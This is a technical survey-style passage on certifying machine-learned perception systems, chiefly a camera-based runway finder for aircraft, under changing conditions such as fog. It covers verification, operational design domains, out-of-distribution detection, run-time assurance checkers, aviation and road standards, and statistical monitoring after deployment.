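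Defenders of the view would reply that the set should contain only what the formula produces, with only β varying. This appears to fit the method of Kumar and colleagues, whose proof requires two changes in a row to equal one change of the combined size, as two layers of fog do. But the resulting guarantee is poor, because the randomised model would have to add a random amount of fog to every camera image. If the extra density is anywhere between 0 and 2 per kilometre, a fall in visibility from 5,000 to 1,500 metres could lower performance by up to 1.4/2, or 70 percentage points. Extra density of up to 10 per kilometre would reduce this to 14 points, but the runway would then disappear from most images. The software would also need the distance to every point in view, which depends on the aircraft position that the system is meant to work out. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future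 research.

Verifying single images looks more promising. As the fog thickens, each pixel's value follows a smooth curve, much as it does when an image rotates, so bounding the curve with straight lines above and below should work here too. The company could prove that an image keeps its correct box at every visibility between 5,000 and 1,500 metres, including those it never rendered. Doing this for a random sample of images would give it strong evidence for its requirement, row by row.

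Such a proof would cover only fog that fits the formula, and real fog can be patchy, put haloes around the approach lights and leave droplets on the lens. Someone would have to compare the formula with photographs of a known runway at measured visibilities. This is easier than testing the detector in every fog, and the comparison would still be valid after the company retrained its model. But it will reveal some error. If the formula is off by up to 5% of full brightness at any pixel, the proof has to allow for every combination of such errors, so it again relies on pixel-by-pixel limits.

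The newest proofs deal mainly with geometry and light. Besides the work on rotation and camera movement, *From Decoupled to Coupled* covers ranges of brightness and all mixtures of up to four altered images. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) wrote in *NNLander-VeriF* that a central challenge in verifying automatic landing was the lack of a mathematical model linking an aircraft's position to its camera image. Engineers can now model that link exactly for flat objects such as runways and road signs, under simplifying assumptions about the lens and about objects that might block the view.

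Recent work on weather tends to rely on measurement. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied fog density and the sun's height to find which conditions most affected five object detectors. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary street-sign classifiers lost nearly 40% of their accuracy between light and heavy snow, while classifiers trained on deliberately difficult examples lost 20 to 25%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* aims instead to guarantee a limit on the share of missed objects in each kind of weather. It sets a separate detection threshold for each kind, which requires labelled images from that weather, and these are scarce. One collection it describes has 101 real foggy images. Even if a detector made no mistakes on them, the 3/n rule would give a limit of about 3%.

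The sets that engineers can describe cover some of the changes a new camera brings. Geometry can describe its mounting angle, and three numbers can describe its tint. Sharpness, noise and image compression would each need their own formula. Glare is harder to describe because it depends on the sun, the shape of the lens and the dirt on it. According to Durand and colleagues, neither pixel limits nor changes of viewpoint cover lens flare and snow.

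Somebody also has to justify the size of the set, and no proof can do that. A mechanic can measure whether a camera sits within one degree of its proper angle, and weather records show how often visibility falls below 1,500 metres. A Wasserstein distance is much harder to defend, because it is an average over all future images and no instrument measures it. An applicant may also be tempted to choose whatever size makes the proof work. Durand and colleagues certified 76% of handwritten digits for camera turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for 5 degrees and none for 10. An applicant could truthfully report only the first figure, so the authority should ask for the limits before it sees the results.

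Suppose the company proved that its runway finder stays within the permitted loss down to a visibility of 1,500 metres. The proof would not cover an approach at 1,200 metres, and it would not help the aircraft detect that visibility had fallen that far.

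## The view that conditions should be limited and departures caught

An aircraft that encounters visibility of 1,200 metres can stop using the runway finder. Many engineers and regulators would therefore certify the company's model only within a written set of conditions, detect when the aircraft leaves them, and then fall back on something already known to be safe. They would tell the company to stop trying to predict how the model behaves everywhere.

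### The case for limits

Aviation already works this way. Airliners have crosswind limits for landing, and when the wind is stronger the crew waits or goes elsewhere. On an instrument approach, the crew descends to a set height and breaks off the landing if the runway is still not in sight, so nobody has to prove how well pilots land when they can't see it.

Limits also keep the company's claims to the conditions that the labelled data came from, where testing can support them. Under this view, the company makes no claim about other conditions, so Detector A's cliff in the thickest fog marks the edge of the ODD and is no longer a reason to reject A.

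Suppose one approach in 1,000 leaves the ODD, and the model would then miss the runway half the time. Without a monitor, that produces one miss in 2,000 approaches. A monitor that catches 95% of departures in time reduces it to one in 40,000. To get the same result by improving the model alone, the company would have to cut the miss rate outside the ODD from 50% to 2.5%, in conditions for which it has few data or none. (The calculation assumes that the model does no worse in the departures the monitor overlooks, which may be optimistic.)

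Regulators have favored this approach. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early learned models for aircraft stay fixed after training and operate within a defined ODD. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a category of automation called "alternative", which performs a task without supervision but may not work in all conditions. The pilot does the task in conditions where the automation doesn't work.

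Once a departure is caught, safety depends on the fallback, which must still work in the changed conditions. Fog that blocks the camera's view also blocks the pilot's, so handing over to a pilot who looks out of the window is a poor fallback. Climbing away works in fog if the aircraft still has enough height and fuel.

### Writing the conditions down

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that, under EASA's guidance, the ODD of a learned component defines where the component must perform as expected and which data developers should collect. Developers therefore have to write the ODD before they collect the data, and it has to be specific enough to show which images they need.

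If the company chose detector A and dropped the thickest fog, its ODD might begin like this.

| Condition | Limits | How the aircraft knows |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 metres | Satellite position, airport database |
| Angle from the centreline | Up to 3 degrees either side | Satellite position, airport database |
| Visibility | At least 1,500 metres | The airport's instruments, by radio |
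| Height of the sun | At least 5 degrees above the horizon | Clock and position |
| Runway surface | Dry or wet, no snow | The airport's report |
| Lens | Clean | Nothing on board measures it |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because a limit is useful in flight only if something can detect when the aircraft crosses it. In this design, a dirty lens can be detected only from the images themselves, if at all.

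Limits on measured conditions need a margin too. If the airport's visibility readings can be 10% too high, the company should require a reading of 1,650 metres to be sure that visibility is at least 1,500. If fog can also reduce visibility by 300 metres between the report and the landing, visibility must be at least 1,800 metres at the time of the report, which requires a reading of 1,980. Each margin makes the system safer but reduces how often it can be used.

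### Checking the data against the conditions

An inspector can check the images against a written ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides this check into completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they cover the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative if they match the frequencies it prescribes.

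Representativeness and completeness conflict. Visibility of 1,500 to 2,000 metres occurs in about 1% of approaches, so a representative set of 10,000 images would contain about 100 of them, or about two for each of the 48 combinations of light, runway surface and camera wear. A complete set of the same size would put about 52 images into each of the 192 combinations left in the ODD, and half of its images would show visibility below 3,000 metres. The company could keep two sets, or one complete set with weights that restore the ordinary frequencies.

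EASA's guidance requires evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the guidance suggests dividing the space of conditions into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension per condition, and assessing how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. The paper describes this evidence as hard to produce when the ODD has many dimensions. With eight conditions split into five ranges each, there are 5^8 = 390,625 boxes, and 10,000 images could occupy at most 2.6% of them.

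The company can delete impossible boxes, such as bright sun at midnight, if it gives a reason. It can also aim to cover every pair of conditions rather than every full combination. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations of ranges, which makes 700 pairwise combinations. Each image covers 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. Those images could reveal problems caused by two conditions together, but one image is very weak evidence about a pair, and the company could still miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions are present.

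Even a full set of boxes could contain nothing but dark runways if nobody had listed the colour of the concrete.

### Inside the ODD but outside what the model has learned

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the problem as nested regions. The ODD is part of the world, and the model learns an approximation of the ODD that doesn't cover all of it. Their example is a model that reads traffic signs for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model can also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

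Snow is outside the runway finder's written limits, and the airport's report should reveal it. An unusually pale runway breaks no written limit, so no instrument will flag it, and the company needs out-of-distribution detection to notice it. If the model has mislearned something that appears often in its training images, neither check will catch the error, because the conditions are permitted and the image looks familiar.

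Engineers therefore need both kinds of monitoring. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) read the certification guidance as calling for both, listing mandatory supervision of the environment during operation and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution.

Limits become less useful as the ODD grows. Hodge and colleagues note that for a car that can drive itself anywhere, the ODD is the whole world, so there are no departures to detect. The car could still encounter many things its model had never learned.

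### How a detector scores an image

An out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how unfamiliar it seems and flags it if the score is too high. Most detectors compute the score in one of four ways.

The cheapest is the model's own confidence, with low confidence counting as unfamiliar. Raw scores of 6 and 0 give a confidence of 99.8%, but so do raw scores of 1 and −5, because the softmax formula depends only on the difference between them. A variant called the energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away:

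score = ln(Σ exp(z(j)))

This total is 6.0 for the first pair and 1.0 for the second. Training tends to raise the raw scores of familiar images, so a low total suggests that the image is new. This is weak evidence, because ordinary training doesn't force the raw scores down on unfamiliar images. Some teams also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

A second family of detectors measures distance. Before giving its answer, a neural network reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, and the detector calculates how far these lie from the features of the training images. Since features vary by different amounts, a common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, measures each difference in units of its usual spread. For features that vary independently,

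distance = √(Σ ((feature − average) / spread)²)

Suppose contrast averages 20 with a spread of 5, and edge straightness averages 10 with a spread of 1. An image with values of 25 and 13 is one spread from the average on contrast and three on straightness, so its distance is √10, or 3.2. An image with values of 35 and 10 is further from the average in raw units, but its distance is only 3.0 because contrast normally varies more. The full formula also allows for features that rise and fall together. The method's weakness is that the network learned these features to find runways, so a lorry on the tarmac may hardly change them.

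Density methods estimate how probable an image is and flag improbable ones. They can fail badly on fog. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each varying independently around mid-grey in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The logarithm of the density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared deviations. In a typical image that sum is about 1,000, so the logarithm is about 500 below its maximum. The density is highest for an image that is mid-grey all over, which practically never occurs in the training data but is roughly what a camera records in very thick fog. A detector that flagged only low densities would rate that image as more familiar than any real runway. One remedy is to flag unusually high densities too. In this example the sum of squares nearly always falls between about 870 and 1,130, so a sum of zero would stand out.

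The fourth kind of detector uses reconstruction error. A second network learns to compress training images into a few numbers and rebuild them, on the assumption that it will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. In a toy version, each image has two pixels, a runway stripe and the tarmac beside it, and the stripe is three times as bright as the tarmac in every training image. One number for overall brightness is then enough to rebuild any of them. The network exactly rebuilds the pair (0.9, 0.3) and the same scene in dimmer light, (0.6, 0.2). The fog in the earlier example turned the first pair into about (0.81, 0.73), which the network rebuilds as (0.95, 0.32). The error is large, so the detector flags the image. But a camera with its cap on gives (0, 0), which also fits the three-to-one rule, so the error is zero and the detector passes the image as familiar.

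All four kinds of score depend on someone's definition of similarity, which may not match the changes that make this model fail, and none can help with the unrepainted taxiway.

### Setting the threshold

Somebody has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The usual method needs only familiar images. The company scores 10,000 that it kept out of training and sets the threshold so that the 500 scored as strangest lie above it. The detector will then raise false alarms on about 5% of images like these.

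The company can measure the detection rate only on unfamiliar images that it has collected. The same threshold might catch 99% of images with snow and 60% of those with smoke, and an average of the two depends on how many of each the engineers put in the test. The rate in an actual eruption or dust storm is unknown. A safety case can therefore support a false-alarm rate for familiar conditions the same way it supports an accuracy figure, by counting, but it can support a detection rate only for named kinds of departure.

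Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. This measure is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't account for how often unfamiliar images occur.

### Most alarms are false when departures are rare

Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones, and one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 familiar frames, which is 49,950. The share of alarms that are true is

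950 / (950 + 49,950) = 1.9%

The detector raises about 53 false alarms for each true one because departures are rare, not because it is faulty. If one frame in ten were unfamiliar, 68% of its alarms would be true. A company that chooses a sensible ODD and keeps to it makes departures rarer still, which lowers the share of true alarms further.

For half of the alarms to be true at the original rate, the company would have to cut false alarms from 5% to about 0.1% of familiar frames. Raising the threshold enough to do this would also let more unfamiliar frames through.

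Waiting for several flagged frames before warning the crew reduces false warnings, but by how much depends on whether false alarms strike frames independently. At ten images a second, the 71 seconds between 6,000 and 1,000 metres contain about 710 frames, of which some 35 would raise false alarms. If those false alarms were independent, a system that required five flagged frames in a row would give a false warning in only about one approach in 4,500. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so if the detector flags the pale concrete at one airport, it will flag it in all 710 frames. In the extreme case where each approach is flagged either throughout or not at all, 5% of familiar approaches would still bring a false warning, five times what the company's requirement allows.

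An advocate of monitoring could reasonably reply that 1.9% may be good enough. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if failing to notice a departure does more than 53 times as much harm as a needless alarm. Smoke detectors are justified in much the same way. A needless climb away from a runway uses fuel and time and carries a small risk, whereas a descent towards a motorway could kill everyone on board. The argument is stronger for an automatic fallback than for a warning light, because a crew that has seen fifty false warnings may not act on the next one.

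A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also raise alarms on images the model gets right and miss errors on familiar ones. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested made many errors on unaltered images, and even a perfect monitor for fog and noise would have caught none of them.

### A checker that watches the aircraft

In another version of this view, a simple program monitors the machine's physical state rather than trying to recognise unfamiliar images. Engineers can verify this program completely, and it takes control from the learned software before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running systems. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight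 controller for normal use and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

Suppose a learned controller steers an airliner's descent, and the company draws a line in the air below the normal path that the aircraft must never cross. Let h be the aircraft's height above that line and v the speed at which it is approaching it. If the checker orders a recovery, up to t seconds may pass before the aircraft responds, including the wait for the next check. In that time the learned controller could make the descent steeper, at up to b metres per second per second. The recovery then slows the descent at a rate of a. The greatest height the aircraft can lose is

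v × t + ½ × b × t² + (v + b × t)² / (2a)

With v at 5 metres per second and t, a and b all equal to 1, this is 5 + 0.5 + 18 = 23.5 metres. If h is larger than this, the checker can leave the learned controller running until the next check. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

This argument relies on only one property of the learned controller, b, the steepest change it can cause. The controller could output random numbers and the aircraft would still stay above the line. No shift in the controller's inputs can invalidate the result, so the company doesn't need to list weather types or set a threshold for how unusual an input can be. The argument still depends on assumptions about the aircraft and the sensors that measure h and v. Ice on the wings might halve a, and then the aircraft could lose 41.5 metres and the checker would act too late. But engineers know a great deal about ice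 on wings, and they can plan for the worst value of a.

The aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended to aircraft systems generally in 2021. It calls the approach run-time assurance and describes its parts: a complex function that nobody can fully verify, a monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. Engineers concentrate their verification on every part except the complex function. Caution has a drawback here too, because the simple controller would do much of the flying if ordinary approaches often came within 23.5 metres of the line.

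The design suits control better than perception, because a checker can judge a control command by where it will take the aircraft. To judge whether a bounding box is around the runway, the checker needs the runway's position. If the aircraft had a simple, verified source for that position, it would hardly need the camera.

A checker could catch some cases where the vision system mistakes a motorway for a runway. From 1,000 metres away, a runway 45 metres wide spans 2.6 degrees and a motorway 20 metres wide spans 1.1 degrees, so a checker that knows the distance could reject a box around the motorway. But a motorway 30 metres wide also spans 2.6 degrees from 667 metres, so the checker needs a distance that does not come from the camera. Otherwise, the camera's error will carry over into the check. The checker could also reject a box that jumps 300 metres between frames, but a box that stays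 on the wrong strip of tarmac would pass this test.

In the unrepainted taxiway example, a verified checker would stop the aircraft from hitting the ground short of the tarmac, but it would still let the aircraft make a smooth, well-controlled landing on the taxiway.

### What the aviation rules require

EASA has moved towards certifying learned systems within declared conditions. In April 2022 it issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a special condition, which is a requirement for designs that existing rules do not adequately cover. It requires applicants to show compliance with each applicable objective in EASA's guidance. In 2024 EASA expanded that guidance in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which includes a worked example similar to the runway finder, based on a visual landing guidance system developed with the company Daedalean. EASA describes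 the document as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance.

The binding version is still to come. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the section of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15, so the Act's robustness requirement could come to apply to the runway finder through this proposal.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency at length, reports that organisations will have to define an operational domain for each AI system and ensure that their training, validation and test data accurately represent it. The proposal calls for them to verify performance and robustness, and it treats behaviour on data from outside the intended domain as one of the problems to address. To monitor systems in service, they must define measurable performance indicators,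 detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace.

The proposal also limits how critical an AI system's function may be, at least initially, and forbids learning during operation. Developers may still update a model offline through a controlled, documented change. The standards cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A runway finder that shows a pilot a box around the runway would probably count as assistance. One that guides an autopilot to the ground in poor visibility might well be too critical to qualify.

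The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) may stop giving answers, or give invented ones without alerting the user. The association considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. An ODD with good monitoring answers part of this objection, because a departure would trigger a warning, but the model would still be opaque.

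EASA lets the organisation choose and justify its own performance indicators rather than setting a number in these rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to put to applicants, who have to answer them with an argument. The questions include where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the applicant will detect drift and falling performance. Older rules for large aircraft do have a numerical standard. They require a failure that could destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, which conventionally means less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, which helps to explain why EASA would begin with less critical functions.

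The proposal has no legal effect yet. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reports that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will build the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's announcement of the first proposal, reproduced by Avionics and Testing Innovations, scheduled the second for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, includes the initial airworthiness rules among those the second proposal would amend. The company would seek approval under those rules.

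In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its guidance. According to EASA, the draft extends the guidance to cover systems that learn by trial and error and operations in which the human user may not be present. Fallbacks that depend on a pilot would not work in those operations.

### What the road rules require

More documents apply to road vehicles, and their demands are more varied. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from known ones, and search for others.

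The standard requires both an argument and numbers, but the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and the testing targets that would show it has met them. If it accepted one dangerous misjudgement in 10 million kilometres, it would need to test for 30 million kilometres without one under the 3/n rule. The test driving would also have to resemble the driving customers will do.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components in vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the component, the data, and measures during operation, and requires an assurance argument linking them. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full standard needs, but must review it within a few years. A manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800 must explain which shifts matter and why its evidence is enough, but the document does not specify,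 for example, how much accuracy a component may lose in fog.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and has been in its third edition since 2023. It requires companies to argue in a safety case that their product is safe, but sets no pass mark for performance. Much of the standard lists topics the safety case must address, including what the vehicle does when it leaves its ODD. The list helps companies avoid omissions and lets assessors identify skipped topics, but it can't show that a company's answers are true.

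The UN's regulations come closest to fixed numbers. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's constant attention. For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, it gives a formula for when the system must avoid a collision. The system must do so if the time to impact, as the other vehicle enters the lane, exceeds

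relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds. A track test can show whether a car meets this limit. The regulation also requires the system to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to an ordinary takeover request before it starts bringing the car to a stop.

The regulation is less exact about changed conditions. The system must have strategies to detect and compensate for surroundings that shorten its sensors' range, for example by slowing down, handing back control or refusing to start. The manufacturer declares the conditions and explains the strategies, and the approval authority assesses them. A broader regulation, covering all automated driving systems, was due for a UN vote in June 2026. The draft relied mainly on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and on a safety case, supported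 by tests and in-service reporting.

None of these road documents specifies what share of departures a system may fail to detect. A carmaker that wanted limits on missed and false warnings, like those in the runway company's requirement, would have to choose the figures itself and persuade an assessor that they were strict enough.

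## The view that assurance must continue in service

Whatever figures the carmaker chose, it would have to defend them before any customer had driven the car. Some engineers and statisticians think that is too early for a final decision. They would make the first approval provisional, let the system operate more widely as evidence accumulates, and revise the safety case whenever real conditions differ from its assumptions.

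Supporters of this view object that a proof and an ODD, which the other two views rely on, both depend on someone's foresight. Landings in service take place in the real mix of conditions, including those nobody listed, so checking those landings afterwards would reveal even the unrepainted taxiway. The company therefore doesn't have to assume which kind of shift has occurred.

According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but that same uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. Society accepts something similar with human drivers. Kalra's testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017), pointed out that passing a road test doesn't prove that someone will drive safely. Teenagers need experience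 to become good drivers, so the law lets them drive under restrictions.

### What a clean record can show

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

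A fleet can gather evidence about less severe harms much sooner. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, which a real fleet is unlikely to achieve.

Large fleets now cover such distances. The robotaxi company Waymo reported 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles for 2024, according to IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers. At that combined rate, 275 million miles would take seven years. The fleet has since grown, and Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, count ten American cities where the service was open to the public by early 2026.

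Developers can't simply add together miles driven in different cities and with different software versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows test evidence to support a reliability claim only for the version that produced it. A developer that retrains its model every few months may never drive 275 million miles with one version.

### Why the past is a weak guide to rare failures

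Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). An observer who initially treats all rates as equally plausible sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should then give each rate a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all rates gives

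P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of another billion, which is the scale that aviation uses for catastrophic failures.

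Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, the expected time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the repaired system for a long time.

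Their argument was about ordinary software in a stable environment, and they were even more cautious about changing environments. They noted that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment was, and so no way to predict a program's reliability in a new one. The runway company can measure visibility, but it has no comparable scale for how unfamiliar a landscape is.

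### Adding what engineers already believe

If observation alone can't support a demanding claim, the claim also needs other evidence, such as design reviews, proofs and earlier tests. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with observed results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains how this changes the meaning of confidence. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 95% confidence means that a fleet whose failure rate exceeds the limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. In Bayesian inference, it means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit.

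Bayesian inference normally needs a prior, a complete set of probabilities for every possible failure rate, but no engineer has one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

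Suppose the runway company's engineers hold this belief about missed runways, and the company wants to claim a miss rate of at most 1%. After a clean record, the worst prior places the 80% at a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, the highest that the belief allows, and the other 20% just above 1%. After n approaches without a miss,

confidence = (0.8 × 0.999^n) / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

The engineers' confidence starts at 80% and reaches 95% after 173 approaches, compared with 299 under the 3/n rule. If they had started at only 50%, they would have needed 326, so a prior belief that weak would not have reduced the number of approaches.

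If the engineers also accept that the miss rate can't be below 0.01%, a single miss in the 173 approaches cuts confidence in the claim from 95% to 18%. The worst prior now has the 80% at that lowest rate, where a miss is least likely. The drop is so large because the engineers were willing to say so little about the miss rate beforehand.

The method keeps the company from claiming more than its prior belief supports, but it doesn't protect the company if that belief is false. The engineers based their 80% on tests before release. If those tests didn't include fog like the coming winter's, the belief doesn't apply to that winter. The 173 clean approaches don't apply either if they all took place in summer.

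### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

A company can deal with part of this problem by keeping the miss rate in each condition separate from how often the condition occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build their reliability model this way. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

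overall error rate = Σ (share of inputs in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

They call the set of shares the operational profile. In their simplest example, the inputs are points on a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimate each cell's share from the density of existing data, and its error rate by testing the model on random points inside it. In a realistic problem, most cells contain no data, so nobody knows the right answer there. For those cells, the method takes a vote among the model's answers, which assumes that the model does better than guessing. That assumption is least safe for inputs unlike anything in the data, which a distribution shift may produce.

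Camera images have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few features, estimate the profile from those, and test only a sample of cells.

When the profile changes, the company can recalculate the overall miss rate, which for detector B rises from 1.25% to 2.3% on the foggy coast. The uncertainty in that rate also changes, by a larger factor. Suppose the company estimated B's 12% miss rate in the thickest fog from only 42 approaches, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. That fog adds 0.025 points to the standard error of the overall rate when it makes up 0.5% of approaches, and 0.5 points on the foggy coast, where it makes up 10%. Ignoring all other uncertainty, the 95% upper bound on the overall miss rate rises from 1.3% to 3.1%.

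This is useful for keeping a safety case up to date as operating conditions change. The airline can count foggy approaches every month from weather reports, without labelled images, and see when a claim starts to depend on little evidence. It can then collect labels for foggy approaches first. But recalculation works only if the error rate within each cell stays the same, and a scratched lens could raise it in every cell at once. Dong and colleagues also assume in their main example that the existing data match the operational profile. They acknowledge that this assumption is often false, because developers tend to collect balanced training data.

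### Detecting a harmful rise in errors

The company has to keep checking the model's answers in service to find out whether the error rates themselves have changed. It could run an ordinary statistical test each week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, but over a year of independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) proposes a sequential test, which a company can check after every new result without adding to the risk of a false alarm. The company first chooses a margin, the rise in error that it will tolerate. The test calculates an upper limit on the old error rate and a running lower limit on the error rate in service, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the margin. Unlike out-of-distribution detection,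 it does not raise an alarm for changes that do no harm. For example, pale concrete would not trigger an alarm if the runway finder still found the runway.

A simple bet shows how such a test can work. Suppose the company will tolerate a miss rate of up to 2%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.5 after every miss and by 0.969 after every success. If the true miss rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, or about 1, so the bet breaks even on average. At lower miss rates it loses money on average. In either case, a known theorem limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The company can therefore raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20 and keep the lifetime risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

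If the miss rate is 5% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 200 approaches, including about ten misses. If the rate is 20%, it takes about 20 approaches, including about four misses. These multipliers work well for a rise to about 5% but poorly for a smaller rise, so practical methods adjust the bet as results come in.

This simple test reacts more slowly after a long period of good service. Suppose the miss rate stays at 1% for 1,000 approaches and then rises to 5%. The stake will have shrunk to less than a billionth by the time the rate rises, and the test will need about 1,500 more approaches to raise an alarm. The company can avoid this delay by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below that, but every reset creates a new chance of a false alarm. If the company also raises the alarm level to 10,000, false alarms will be at least 10,000 approaches apart on average.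 Detecting a rise to 5% then takes about 570 approaches, including about 28 misses.

All these numbers count labelled approaches. If the company takes a week to recover an aircraft's records and compare them with the survey map, flights continue in the meantime. In medicine, the label may depend on a biopsy or months of follow-up.

Data from service cannot always show whether a warning was correct, because acting on the warning can change what happens. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor does nothing, later recordings may show whether the plan was safe. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened without the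 braking, which again depends on a model of the world.

The level of detail in the records also matters. In an example from the same paper, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", a reader could not rule out that all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the runway finder, each record should therefore include the type of error, the visibility and the software version.

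### Feeding a detector into a model of risk

A system can respond to a suspected shift before labels arrive if it can judge what the shift would mean for safety. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on a simulated platoon of self-driving vehicles that follow a leader at a short distance. A neural network reads speed-limit signs. A second program, SafeML, compares the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign the network reported, and flags the image if the colours differ too much.

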